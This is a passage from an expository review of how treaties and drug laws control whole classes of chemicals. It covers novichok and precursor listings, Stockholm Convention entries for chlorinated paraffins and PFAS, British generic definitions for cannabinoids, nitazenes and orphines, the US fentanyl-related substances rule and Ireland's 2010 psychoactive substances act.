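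The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, supported their argument. Kelle reports that the OPCW analysed samples at Germany's request and found a nerve agent related to the newly listed chemicals but absent from all the schedules. This shows that the gap was real, but it is not evidence of displacement, since the makers may have had the agent long before the amendment. It is also unclear whether a broader family would have prevented the attack, because using any toxic chemical to poison someone was already illegal and people running a secret programme do not file declarations. A broader entry would, however, have placed the agent under the rules on production and inspection, so that an undeclared stock would have been a breach even without proof of its purpose.

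The amendment also added no precursors, the chemicals used to make the final agent. All four new entries are in the part of Schedule 1 for toxic chemicals. Costanzi and Koblentz later proposed that states fill this gap by listing novichok precursors by family instead of naming them one by one. They proposed the same for the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries to coordinate controls on chemicals, which had added novichok precursors to its own list after the Salisbury attack.

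The argument for listing precursors by family is much the same as for weapons. If a list names only some of the possible ingredients for a large family of agents, a maker may be able to substitute a closely related chemical, and the exporter who ships it breaks no rule based on the list. There is also a precedent, since two of the four precursor entries in Schedule 1 are already families. One of those families has only four members, so a family entry for precursors need not be enormous.

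Precursors are more likely than nerve agents to have legitimate uses. Schedule 2 precursors are used in medicines, inks, plastics and flame retardants. A broad family of controlled precursors could cover many harmless shipments, and customs officers would have to recognise its members from trade names and paperwork. This is already hard with lists of names and registry numbers, which is why the Stimson Center has promoted software for checking chemicals against the schedules. The case for a precursor family depends on how many of its members are traded, which states would need to find out before choosing the permitted groups.

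Kelle draws a different lesson from the Navalny case and the amendment: any list has limits as a way to put a general ban into practice. Kelle therefore recommended that states reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference. This is compatible with the proposals for wider families, though it doesn't directly address them, and Costanzi and Koblentz also regard the criterion as a pillar of the convention. The criterion covers every poison used as a weapon, but inspectors still need to know in advance which factories to visit and which chemicals to ask about. States had not filled the gaps by November 2024, when the OPCW guide to the schedules showed no additions after the four entries of 2019.

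## Group listings of industrial chemicals under the Stockholm Convention

The entries for nerve agents describe single molecules, so a chemist can check a sample against the formula. Industrial pollutants are often harder to identify this way. Some leave the factory as mixtures of thousands of different molecules, and others do harm mainly after sunlight or bacteria have turned them into other compounds. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants has a type of entry for each case.

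### From pesticides to groups

When states adopted the convention in 2001, it covered twelve pollutants, eight of them pesticides such as aldrin and DDT. The list already included some groups. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which electrical firms used as insulating oil, are a family of 209 compounds, and dioxins and furans are also families. States have since added 22 more pollutants, according to *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks. Many of the recent additions are groups of industrial chemicals found in products from cars to inhalers.

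Industrial chemicals are listed as groups partly because of how companies make and sell them. A farmer buys a pesticide for its active ingredient, so the maker has to know what that ingredient is and name it on the label. A firm that buys a plasticiser wants flexible plastic and does not much care which molecules the plasticiser contains. Group listings also address substitution, since a factory that has to give up a molecule with eight carbon atoms can often make the one with nine instead.

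Before states vote on an addition, a review committee of 31 experts must find that the chemical lasts in the environment, builds up in living things, travels far from its source and harms people or nature. The committee then weighs the alternatives and the costs of control. It assesses a pesticide as one substance, but when it reviews a group, it must also decide which chemicals the group includes.

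### Chlorinated paraffins: a range of measurable properties

Manufacturers add chlorinated paraffins to PVC to make it flexible, and to the fluids that cool and lubricate metal-cutting tools. To make these chemicals, producers pass chlorine through a blend of paraffins, which are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. Chlorine atoms replace some of the hydrogen, more or less at random.

That randomness is why nobody can name every molecule in the product. There are 2,002 ways to place five chlorine atoms on a straight chain of 14 carbons if each carbon holds at most one. This counts each molecule twice, once from each end of the chain, so there are 1,001 different molecules. A carbon can also hold two chlorines, or three at the end of the chain, which raises the number to 3,640. These molecules all share one molecular formula, and a commercial product contains many formulas.

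The convention therefore sets limits on chain length and chlorine content, which a laboratory can measure.

| | Short-chain entry (2017) | Medium-chain entry (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms in the chain | 10 to 13 | 14 to 17 |
| Chlorine by weight | More than 48% | 45% or more |
| Alternative test | None | At least 5 chlorine atoms on chains of 14 or 15 carbons, or 6 on chains of 16 or 17 |
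| Content too high to excuse as a trace | 1% or more | More than 3% |

The chlorine counts in the newer entry's alternative test apply the 45% limit to single molecules, which matters for mixtures. On a 14-carbon chain, four chlorine atoms make up about 42% of the weight and five make up about 48%, so five is the lowest number that reaches the limit. If a factory sells a 14-carbon product with an average of four chlorines per molecule, the product as a whole is below 45%, but some of its molecules will have five or six chlorines. Under the alternative test, the presence of those molecules is enough to bring the product within the entry.

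Applied strictly, that test would cover any paraffin containing even a few of the molecules in question. The convention generally disregards unintentional traces, and the United Nations amendment text limits this allowance for medium-chain paraffins to 3% of a product's weight. States are to review the limit regularly, with the aim of lowering it.

The 3% figure was a compromise. Several committee members recalled in 2025 that states had chosen it to make the amendment easier to ratify, and the Japanese member said it reflected what production processes could achieve. An environmental group, Alaska Community Action on Toxics, wanted 0.1%. The Indian member thought the review should concentrate on adding or extending exemptions instead. The committee put off deciding the terms of the review until its 2026 meeting.

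Defining a class by a measurable property is useful only if someone measures that property. The aerospace industry's international association told the committee that it had identified 82 registry numbers to ask suppliers about, besides long-chain paraffins that might contain medium-chain ones. European carmakers said that suppliers resisted such questions about long-chain products, which no law required them to track. Laboratory work is also slow. A co-chair of the group that monitors listed pollutants reported that analysing the baseline for chlorinated paraffins had taken a year. The amendment lets producers report how much 14- to 17-carbon paraffin was in the raw material instead of reporting the chlorinated molecules, which are harder to test for.

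The two entries also show how defining a class by chain length can encourage substitution with chemicals just outside the range. Medium-chain paraffins were an obvious replacement for short-chain ones in many uses, and the convention did not list them until eight years after the short-chain group. The short-chain group spent about ten years under review before the committee recommended listing it, whereas the medium-chain group went from initial screening to listing in a little over three. Neither entry covers chains of 18 carbons or more.

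### PFOA and its relatives: a parent and what turns into it

The second method covers chemicals that are a concern because of what they break down into. Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, contain carbon atoms on which fluorine has replaced all the hydrogen. Manufacturers value them because they repel water, oil and dirt. The bond between carbon and fluorine is so strong that when a larger PFAS molecule breaks down in the environment, the fluorinated part usually survives. Over the years, a jacket coating can break down into perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which is toxic and builds up in people.

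The 2019 entry for PFOA covers the acid, its salts and "PFOA-related compounds", meaning any substances that degrade to PFOA, because a ban on PFOA alone would leave out most of its sources. That definition alone would be difficult to apply, because it depends on what happens to a substance over years or decades. The entry therefore also specifies that related compounds include anything containing a chain of seven fully fluorinated carbons attached to another carbon.

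States have listed groups of chemicals this way twice more, with different wording each time. In 2022 they listed PFHxS, an acid with a six-carbon chain that had replaced an earlier banned chemical in some uses. In 2025 they listed the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which are similar to PFOA but have longer carbon chains.

| Entry | Fluorinated carbons in the parent's chain | What makes a compound "related" | Main exclusions |
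|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA (2019) | 7 | It degrades to PFOA | Chains capped with fluorine, chlorine or bromine; longer acids; some fluoropolymers |
| PFHxS (2022) | 6 | It contains a specified sulphur-bearing group and potentially degrades to PFHxS | None |
| Long-chain acids (2025) | 8 to 20 | It is a precursor and may transform into one of the acids | Chains bonded directly to fluorine, chlorine or bromine; anything under the PFOA entry |

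The words "potentially" and "may" allow a regulator to act when there is a plausible chemical route from a coating to PFHxS, without waiting for an experiment to prove that the coating degrades that way, which might take years. The drawback is that a company may have to give up a compound that would never have broken down into PFHxS.

A single atom can decide whether the PFOA entry covers a compound. Perfluorooctyl bromide, which drug companies use to make the particles in some inhalers, has a fluorinated chain that ends in bromine, so the entry excludes it. The iodide it is made from has iodine in the same place, which the entry does not exclude, so states had to write an exemption for it that runs until 2036 at the latest. The pharmaceutical industry told the committee in 2025 that it used around 15 tonnes of the bromide a year for one type of inhaler, and estimated that less than six grams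 of the iodide escaped into the environment.

Governments often correct broad entries through exemptions like this one. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) records eight exemptions for PFOA and none for PFHxS. The 2025 conference went beyond the committee's advice and added exemptions for all three of that year's listings. IPEN, a network of environmental groups, complained that governments had inserted many of them "just in case". The Chinese committee member said governments ask for exemptions because they are unsure whether their industries use the chemicals at all, an explanation that fits group listings well.

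It is hard to say how many compounds these entries cover. If the formula in the 2025 entry includes branched chains, as its wording allows, the counting method used for the sarin family gives about nine million possible acids, almost none of which have been made. The related compounds cannot be counted, because they include polymers and coatings that nobody has made yet.

### Indicative lists

A customs officer cannot tell from a shipping document what will become of a molecule. States therefore asked the convention's secretariat to compile, in consultation with the review committee, indicative lists of known members of each group. A working group of the committee prepares and revises the drafts. The lists serve roughly the same purpose as the names "sarin" and "soman" beneath a nerve-agent formula, but they are far longer and are not part of the treaty text.

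In its *Call for comments on indicative lists for long-chain PFCAs, PFOA and PFHxS*, the UK's environment department describes the lists as extensive but not exhaustive, and the entry in Annex A as the primary point of reference. A company cannot defend itself on the grounds that its compound is not listed, and a compound listed by mistake is not banned if it falls outside the definition.

At the committee's 2025 meeting, the Chinese member, Xuezhi Xiao, asked whether the lists were part of the convention and whether the full conference had to adopt them. The Swiss member replied that they were guidance, and the chair said that the legal obligation came from the definition in the listing. Xiao still considered the lists' status unclear and suggested that the conference might need to settle it.

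More specifically, Xiao complained that some substances appeared on both the PFOA list and the long-chain list. This overlap is hard to avoid because a precursor with eight fluorinated carbons can keep them all and become a long-chain acid, or lose one and become PFOA. The 2025 entry gives priority to the PFOA entry, and the working group added notes to explain this, but a trader who finds the same compound on both lists may not know which exemptions apply. Observers had other doubts about which substances belonged on the lists. Sweden's observer thought certain fluorinated aldehydes and ketones did not belong with the long-chain acids.

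Users asked for more than the lists could provide. Kenya's member asked whether they could show what each substance is used for, which the Swiss member said was impossible. A plastics trade body asked for standard laboratory methods. Companies also care about individual items on the lists. Defra, the British environment department, published a response from AGC Chemicals Europe about a single registry number, which covers a mixture of fluorinated compounds with 5 to 18 carbons.

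The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee took note of the lists for PFOA, PFHxS and the long-chain acids. It dropped a reference to a fourth list, for the related chemical PFOS, after Xiao objected that the committee had no mandate for it. It then set up a working group for a further review and invited comments by 31 March 2026. Revised lists followed, and Defra's *Call for comments on a revised indicative list for long-chain PFCAs* (2026) gave British companies until 1 May to respond. The Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* shows that the lists were on the agenda again when the committee met in Rome that September.

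### How much evidence a group needs

The hardest question about any group is how many of its members need testing. The committee split over this in 2025, when it considered dioxins and furans that contain bromine, or both bromine and chlorine. Up to 4,200 such compounds are theoretically possible, and scientists have data on only some. The drafters filled the gaps by "read-across", inferring the properties of an untested chemical from those of a similar one that has been studied. The chlorinated dioxins, which were already listed, were the obvious comparison.

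Chemicals in the group with four to eight halogen atoms clearly lasted long enough in the environment to qualify, those with two or three probably did, and those with one probably did not. An American observer suggested limiting the group to chemicals with four or more. Most committee members were ready to approve the risk profile and collect more data afterwards. The members from India and China were not convinced, and Xiao argued that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the group to advance. The committee did not reach consensus and deferred the matter to 2026.

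Narrowing the group would also do some harm, but not much, because these chemicals are by-products of burning and recycling, so no manufacturer can switch from a listed version to an unlisted one. When companies make a group of chemicals on purpose, they are likely to switch to the members left out of the listing for lack of data.

### The dispute over PFAS as one class

The main argument for controlling all PFAS together is that manufacturers can replace a restricted one with another, as they have often done. Some factories replaced PFOA with a shorter compound known as GenX, which was later found in rivers and drinking water. The convention has listed PFAS a few at a time, starting with PFOS in 2009 and continuing in 2019, 2022 and 2025, which is slow for a class with thousands of members.

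Treating PFAS as a single class requires a definition, and the most widely used one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Since 2021 it has defined PFAS, with a few exceptions, as any substance containing at least one carbon atom with three fluorines attached, or one in the middle of a chain with two. That carbon must not also hold hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. About seven million entries in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, meet this purely structural test, including the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac). The OECD cautioned that the label does not indicate whether a substance is harmful, and left regulators free to choose a narrower scope.

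In January 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed an EU-wide restriction on PFAS, using nearly the same definition. It covers more than 10,000 substances but excludes the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, which other laws govern. The five countries preferred a general ban with longer deadlines for uses that lacked alternatives. The European Chemicals Agency received over 5,600 comments. In August 2025 the countries published a revised proposal, in which they also considered letting some industries continue to use PFAS if they controlled their emissions. The agency planned to complete its scientific and economic opinions by the end of 2026. The European Commission would then draft the law and put it to the member states.

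Supporters of the class approach cite persistence as well as substitution. If a chemical does not break down, every release adds to the amount already in soil and water, and nobody will be able to remove it if scientists discover in thirty years that it is harmful. Supporters therefore argue that waiting for toxicity data on each member means waiting until the damage is permanent. Their argument assumes that some untested PFAS will prove toxic, not that all PFAS are.

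Industry groups reply that the class combines very different substances. PFOA dissolves in water and enters the blood. Fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick pans, cable insulation and medical tubing, have molecules so large that they hardly enter living cells. Some refrigerant gases are also PFAS under the OECD definition. Makers of semiconductors and medical devices say that they have no substitute for PFAS in certain uses, so a general ban would stop them from making the products involved. Critics of the industry answer that factories have released harmful PFAS while making fluoropolymers, and that a plastic that is safe in use still has to be disposed of.

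The arguments for and against regulating PFAS as a class are each partly right, because they rest on different properties. Nearly all PFAS either persist or break down into substances that do, but their toxicity and usefulness vary widely. A class defined by fluorinated carbons therefore suits a rule about permanent contamination well but a rule about poisoning poorly. The Stockholm Convention requires evidence of all four of persistence, accumulation, long-range travel and harm, so an entry for all PFAS would have trouble passing its review unless states changed the criteria. The European proposal does not have to meet those four tests, but it must address thousands of uses at once.

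## Generic drug definitions in British and American law

Class listings are riskier in drug law than in chemical weapons law. Most relatives of sarin have never been made, but a close relative of a street drug may be a licensed medicine or one of thousands of compounds that a drug company has in storage. Britain and the United States have still gone beyond the United Nations lists and banned whole families of drugs by chemical structure.

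### How Britain drafts a definition

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into Classes A, B and C, which set the maximum penalties. Supplying a Class A drug can bring up to life imprisonment, and possessing one up to seven years, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2)* (2024) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Separate regulations from 2001 determine who may handle each drug. Even laboratory research on drugs in Schedule 1 of those regulations, the strictest schedule, requires a Home Office licence.

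The Act names many drugs individually, but it also contains generic definitions, or class listings. Like the sarin entry in the Chemical Weapons Convention, each specifies which changes to a core structure it covers. It leaves out any compound that the Act already names. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), an independent body that the Act set up, writes the proposed wording, and the government decides whether to put it to Parliament.

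ACMD (2026) published definitions in April 2026 for the orphines, synthetic opioids that suppliers were trying out as alternatives to drugs already under control. ACMD used patents, scientific papers and old animal tests to work out which parts of the molecule matter for opioid activity. It then compared its ideas with a German law that defines the same family with two structural diagrams and a list of changes. British drafters have to use words alone, and a single definition would have been long and confusing, so ACMD wrote two. It added some variants that the German law missed, including one that a Welsh testing service had already identified. It also copied German clauses on variants that nobody had yet reported, but conceded that some people might think those clauses unnecessary.

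The definitions also had to leave out useful drugs. The chemist who developed the orphines in the 1960s also made related compounds with much weaker opioid activity, and some of these became antipsychotic medicines. The British medicines regulator told ACMD it had no record of clinical trials, unlicensed imports or pending applications for any of the compounds ACMD had identified.

Regulators consult industry before a definition becomes law mainly because their own records do not show what companies have in their laboratories. When Britain was preparing a definition for the nitazene opioids, the Home Office asked academics and chemical and pharmaceutical companies whether any of the compounds covered by the definition had legitimate uses. They mentioned only possible research, which a licence could allow, so the government did not change the wording.

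Consultation takes time, though, and the ACMD considered skipping it for the orphines. The minister accepted both definitions in May 2026, but the Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines* (2026) warned that permanent control could take months because both Houses of Parliament must approve it. In the meantime the government used the quickest measure available, a temporary order that names seven orphines and leaves out the generic definitions. It has been in force since 11 June 2026. The Home Office's *Circular 002/2026* (2026) explains that the order covers only those seven because the evidence of immediate risk was strongest for them.

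### The cannabinoid definition of 2016

Britain learned why consultation matters from its controls on synthetic cannabinoids, the drugs sold as "Spice". Its first generic definition for them took effect at the end of 2009. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) had based it on the drugs then on sale and their close chemical relatives. Makers switched to drugs it didn't cover, and a broader definition followed in early 2013. When a third generation of drugs fell outside that definition too, ACMD proposed a much broader one in November 2014.

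The new definition divided a known cannabinoid, JWH-018, into four linked parts. A compound could keep each part or replace it with a listed alternative. Counting the originals, there were 11 options for the first part, 8 for the second, 6 for the third and 19 for the fourth, which gives 10,032 basic frameworks. Some of the options are large families, so the real number is higher.

These frameworks could also carry any number of "univalent substituents", which are atoms or groups that attach by a single bond. The term covers a very large share of the groups chemists work with. Suppose a framework has five free positions, each of which can stay empty or hold one group. Eight possible groups would give 9⁵ = 59,049 versions of the framework, and 100 would give 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion.

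In March 2015, before the definition became law, ACMD reported that the draft covered zafirlukast, an asthma medicine, and two opioids already in Class A. In January 2016 it recommended ten exemptions and, in the same document, added two core structures and four secondary ones (ACMD, 2016). The final text, in force from 14 December 2016, exempted twelve compounds by name, including two medicines unrelated to Spice, atorvastatin, which millions of people take for high cholesterol, and losartan, which treats high blood pressure.

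Exempting medicines by name protected the products that someone had thought to check, but not compounds in research collections, most of which have no common name and are unlikely to be on any regulator's list. Researchers complained, and in July 2017 the Home Secretary asked ACMD to look into the problem. ACMD recommended narrower wording that December, and the government accepted it in January 2019. It took effect on 15 November 2019, almost three years after the original wording.

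The correction was small. The Home Office's *Circular 009/2019* (2019) prints the old and new texts, which list the same alternatives for the four parts. The new text replaces "univalent substituents" with eight kinds of group and drops the twelve named exemptions, apparently because the narrower rule no longer covered those compounds. A long list of exemptions can be a sign that a definition has the wrong scope.

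### What over-coverage cost researchers

ACMD's *Considerations of barriers to research* (2021) gives the best figures on how far the definition overreached. ACMD invited evidence in February 2020 and received 19 responses, three of them from pharmaceutical companies. The companies reported that the 2016 definition had multiplied the number of controlled compounds in their collections by between 8.5 and 150. The 2019 revision reduced the number affected by a maximum of 60% to 91%, depending on the company. If a company's number of controlled compounds had increased 150-fold, a 91% cut would still leave it with more than 13 times as many as before 2016. Companies reported storing between 6,000 and 13,000 compounds that counted as synthetic cannabinoids.

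Many of the compounds that fit the legal description of a synthetic cannabinoid did not pose the harm the law was meant to prevent. Synthetic cannabinoids intoxicate people by activating a receptor in the brain called CB1, and companies seldom develop compounds that activate it strongly. The companies were mostly concerned about compounds that fit the description but had no CB1 activity.

The burden arose because companies test compounds in plates with up to 1,536 wells, each holding a different compound, and a single plate may contain both controlled and uncontrolled compounds that are hard to separate. Each licence covers one building. A first licence cost £3,133 to £4,700 and, according to academics, took about a year to obtain. One PhD student looking for new cancer treatments did not know the compounds were controlled until a supplier asked for a licence. The university had none, and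 getting one would have taken nine months, so the student changed direction and moved to the company sponsoring the work. Another respondent said that delays in shipping samples had driven research programmes out of Britain.

ACMD acknowledged that this evidence has limits. Organisations that had no trouble had little reason to reply. Import and export licences cost only £24, usually arrived the next working day, and numbered fewer than about 50 a year for synthetic cannabinoids. But a low number of licences could also mean that companies had taken the work elsewhere.

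The responses also suggest that named drugs and generic definitions burden different groups. Seven of the eight universities reported barriers from individually named drugs, and only three from the generic definition. All three pharmaceutical companies reported barriers from the generic definition, and only one from named drugs. A university group that studies a few well-known drugs can look them up, but a company with a huge collection of compounds needs expensive software to find which ones fit a structural description. Only one of the nine academic respondents had such software.

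Drug Science, a British research organisation, concluded that the government should test and ban specific drugs instead of chemical classes, as the UN does. In 2021 the ACMD considered going back to naming individual drugs but rejected the idea because every new drug would then need its own decision. It also considered exempting compounds that laboratory tests had shown to be inactive at CB1. This would have addressed the complaint directly, but the law would have had to specify the tests, and researchers would still have needed a licence to hold a compound while testing it.

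ACMD recommended changing the duties instead of the definition. Existing rules exempted scientific samples of under 1 milligram. ACMD proposed letting research organisations hold and use up to 100 milligrams of any compound under the cannabinoid definition, roughly what the early stages of drug discovery require. But some cannabinoids are so strong that 100 milligrams contains many doses. German law had gone further by excluding recognised scientific uses from the ban, although its cannabinoid definition was broader than Britain's. The German government told ACMD that it knew of no complaints from researchers and no drug suppliers who had tried to pass as scientists.

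The German example suggests that a broad class does much less damage if people with a legitimate reason to hold the substances are exempt from the duties. Britain has gone only part of the way towards such an exemption. Nick Hurd, the minister at the time, wrote that the researchers the government consulted had accepted the 2019 wording as a "partial solution", but he did not promise the longer-term changes they wanted (Hurd 2019). The government later agreed in principle to drop the licence requirement for giving Schedule 1 drugs to people in approved studies (Home Office, *Government response to the ACMD's report on barriers to research part 2*). That helps clinical trials but does little for a company screening compounds years before any trial.

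The definition was too broad for researchers, but it also missed some of the drugs it was meant to cover. In April 2021 the UN added two synthetic cannabinoids to its lists. The British definition already covered one of them, MDMB-4en-PINACA, so Britain needed no new law for it. The other, cumyl-pegaclone, fell outside the definition because it had a different core, and adding more permitted attachments would not have brought it in.

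### The nitazenes: widening a definition again and again

With the nitazenes, the problem was mostly that too few compounds were covered. In July 2022, ACMD proposed a generic definition for these very potent opioids and a list of individual names. It then published addenda as laboratories identified new nitazenes.

| Date of ACMD's advice | Newly detected nitazene | Covered by the latest wording? | Result |
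|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | N-desethyl isotonitazene | Yes | No change to the definition |
| October 2023 | Three compounds, including N-desethyl etonitazene | Yes | No change to the definition |
| October 2023 | Ethyleneoxynitazene | No | Wider draft in December 2023 |
| April 2024 | Methylenedioxynitazene | No | Wider draft, which became law in January 2025 |
| November 2024 | Aminoisotonitazene | No | Wider draft |
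| October 2025 | Ethylene etonitazene and ethylene isotonitazepyne | No | Wider draft |

The original draft worked fairly well at first, covering the new compound that ACMD reported in December 2022 and three of the four that ACMD (2023) reported the following October. If the draft had already been law, the four drugs it covered would have been illegal from the day they appeared.

The exception was ethyleneoxynitazene. In December, ACMD (2023) widened the draft to cover this compound's type as well as the compound itself, reasoning that makers could produce other variants. It also borrowed some wording from other countries' controls, although it knew of no compound that they covered and its own draft missed.

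Despite its extra margin, the December draft did not cover methylenedioxynitazene, which the ACMD had learned of by April 2024, so it added another clause (ACMD, 2024). Parliament approved this version. In November 2024, before the definition took effect, the ACMD reported that it did not cover aminoisotonitazene (ACMD, 2024). The definition came into force on 15 January 2025, and on 29 January the government agreed to consult on widening it. By October, the ACMD had found two more compounds that the wider draft would not have covered (ACMD, 2025).

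The wording covered four of the nine new compounds in the table, but the table understates what the definition achieved. ACMD wrote the early addenda to add names to the list, so they mention compounds that the draft covered as well as one that it missed. It wrote the later addenda because drugs kept appearing that fell outside the definition. Once the definition was law, a new nitazene that fitted it was illegal at once and needed no addendum.

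The definitions missed these drugs because drafters worked from known members of the class. Drafters can see which parts of the molecule manufacturers have already changed, and they write clauses that allow for more changes of those kinds. The resulting definition covers new combinations of familiar changes but often misses a change that no known member has, so manufacturers who want to stay legal have a strong incentive to look for one. Each addendum covered the latest drug and some related compounds, but only after someone had found the drug in circulation.

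ACMD has been trying to anticipate this. The November 2024 draft covered a further type of variant because of laboratory findings that chemists had published in 2021. The orphine definitions of 2026 include variants that nobody has seen. Such guesses carry little risk when a family has no known legitimate use. For the nitazenes, where companies raised no objection, an unnecessary clause does very little harm, while a missing one may lead to deaths. With the cannabinoids, however, one broad phrase had covered thousands of research compounds. How far to draft beyond the known members therefore depends on whether similar compounds have legitimate uses, which only a consultation is likely to reveal.

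Widening a definition was also slower than adding a name. ACMD flagged ethyleneoxynitazene in October 2023, and by 20 March 2024 Britain had put it in Class A by name, along with 13 other nitazenes. One of those, N-desethyl etonitazene, did not come under international control until May 2026. For aminoisotonitazene, ACMD recommended wider wording instead of a name. Thirteen months later, the minister was still promising a consultation on both this change and the one from October 2025, according to the Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's sixth addendum advice on nitazenes* (2025). This comparison slightly overstates how quickly names can be added, because an order was already in preparation when ethyleneoxynitazene turned up. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 already banned selling drugs outside the definition for their effects, though with lower penalties.

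### The American rule for fentanyl's relatives

The United States used a class rule as its emergency measure, whereas Britain later listed the orphines by name. American law keeps fentanyl itself in Schedule II because doctors use it to treat pain. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and people may handle them only for federally approved research. On 6 February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) put "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I for two years, after finding that they posed an imminent hazard to public safety.

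The definition starts from the fentanyl molecule and lists five kinds of modification. Three replace part of the molecule with another part of a similar type. The other two attach groups, chosen from a list, at particular places. The class includes any substance related to fentanyl by one or more of these modifications, unless the authorities have already listed it individually.

Five kinds of modification can combine in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways. If each kind offered only five choices, there would be 6⁵ − 1 = 7,775 substances. This hypothetical total shows how a short definition can cover what the Congressional Research Service describes as thousands of chemicals.

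The temporary order lasted much longer than two years. To make it permanent, the DEA would have had to go through a formal rulemaking process. Nobody knew the effects, risk of abuse or medical value of many drugs in the class, and this appears to have stopped the agency from trying. Congress can also add drugs to the schedules by passing a law, and officials from the DEA and the health department asked it to do so. Congress extended the temporary order several times while it debated the alternatives.

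The extensions ended on 16 July 2025, when President Trump signed the U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), usually called the HALT Fentanyl Act. It put the same class in Schedule I permanently. The Attorney General may publish a list of known members, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not listed. The indicative lists under the Stockholm Convention have much the same status, except that the American list is optional.

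### The case that the class is too broad

Critics of the fentanyl rule argue that it includes substances with little or no opioid activity. The definition refers only to structure, and a small change to a molecule can stop it from acting on the body in the same way, as the antipsychotic relatives of the orphines show. The Congressional Research Service reports this argument but gives no figure for how many of the substances are inactive. Critics also object that Congress placed thousands of substances in the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse without knowing what many of them do. The British figures on cannabinoids show that a structural rule can cover many inactive compounds, but they are only a rough guide to fentanyl because the cannabinoid definition allowed almost any attachment, while the American one lists what may be attached.

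The same definition can also miss dangerous drugs. It excludes opioids unrelated to fentanyl, such as the nitazenes, and relatives of fentanyl with a modification not among the five.

The objection matters most in sentencing. American law already set mandatory minimum prison terms for making or selling large amounts of fentanyl or "any analogue" of it, and the HALT Fentanyl Act adds fentanyl-related substances to those provisions. The definition has no test of effect, so a court considers what the substance is made of, not whether it could have hurt anyone. A mixture counts if it contains any amount of a fentanyl-related substance. Some commentators also worry about people who carry such a substance without knowing it.

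It is hard to say how often this leads to an unjust sentence. A dealer has little reason to sell a powder that does nothing, so prosecutions over inactive members of the class may be rare. Still, other bills offered defendants more protection. The SAFE Act, introduced in the same Congress, would have exempted fentanyl-related substances from those mandatory minimums. It would also have let courts resentence someone convicted over a substance that the government later moved to a lighter schedule or removed from the schedules.

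The third complaint is that the controls hinder research. Scientists who need special permission to study a substance are less likely to discover that it is harmless or useful, and without that discovery it stays in the strictest category. The ACMD described the same problem in Britain, where the difficulty of working with compounds under the cannabinoid definition made it less likely that anyone would produce evidence for relaxing the controls.

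### Replies and remedies

Supporters of the class rule reply that the alternatives leave too much uncovered. Makers can keep ahead of a law that lists each relative of fentanyl by name, and the DEA has doubts about relying on similarity to listed drugs instead. Supporters would rather ban some harmless substances that hardly anyone wants than wait for deaths before banning each dangerous one. In the earlier arithmetic, they think a miss is many times worse than a needless control. That is plausible for opioids this potent, but the argument holds only if needless controls do little harm, which depends largely on how the law treats researchers and whether a harmless substance can be removed from control.

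The U.S. Congress responded to the research complaint with changes that apply to every drug in Schedule I. They speed up approval for research that the health, defence or veterans' departments conduct or fund, and for studies of experimental medicines under an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration. A researcher already registered to work with Schedule I or II drugs can send a notice naming the substance and the quantity, and start 30 days later. If the researcher is not registered, the government has 45 days from a complete notice to grant a registration or begin proceedings to refuse it.

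Other provisions deal with problems much like those that British laboratories described:

- One registration can cover several sites of the same institution in a single city or county, whereas a British licence covers one building.
- Colleagues of a registered researcher may work with a substance without registering separately.
- A registered researcher may make small quantities for a study without a manufacturer's registration.
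- Researchers who already have a Schedule I registration can continue studying a substance that the government adds to the schedule, provided they apply within 90 days.

These are real improvements, especially compared with the year a British academic might wait for a licence. They would help less with the drug companies' problem. A company that screens its own collection with its own money, long before it has a medicine to test on people, does not qualify for the faster approval. Even a researcher who qualifies must name each substance in the notice, which is manageable for one compound but not for several thousand. The Act also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to study research on fentanyl under the faster procedure and report within a year.

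The HALT Fentanyl Act has no quick route for removing a substance from the class. The SAFE Act and two bills from the previous Congress would have created one for any member that turned out to pose little or no risk of abuse. The DEA can still move a substance to a less restrictive schedule, or off the schedules, through its ordinary rulemaking, and Congress can do the same by passing another law. The government was able to add thousands of substances at once without evidence about each, but removing one still requires the slow process that the class rule was meant to avoid.

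A fast way to remove substances from the class would have helped mainly the few that are of commercial interest, since someone still has to pay for the tests. Another proposal, from 2019, would have changed the definition itself by controlling any substance that activates the receptor through which opioids work. That definition would exclude the inactive relatives of fentanyl and include dangerous opioids with quite different structures, but it would also include morphine.

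## Definitions by effect or purpose

A rule covering every substance that activates the opioid receptor would have moved American law from defining drugs by their chemical structure towards defining them by their effect. Ireland and Britain had already gone much further by banning the sale of almost anything that alters the mind. The Chemical Weapons Convention is even wider, treating any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose.

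### Ireland's ban on sale

In early 2010 Ireland had about a hundred "head shops", which sold pipes, cannabis paraphernalia and drugs that no law yet covered ("legal highs"). In May the government controlled about 200 substances by name, and some shops restocked with others that were not on the list. Parliament then passed the Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010, which took effect that August.

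The Irish Act covers any substance that can stimulate or depress the central nervous system enough to cause hallucinations or a significant change in functions such as thinking, mood or movement. It also covers substances that cause dependence. Selling one is an offence if the seller knows the buyer wants it for human consumption, or is reckless about whether that is so. Police can also serve a notice requiring a shop to stop selling, and ask a court for an order if it continues.

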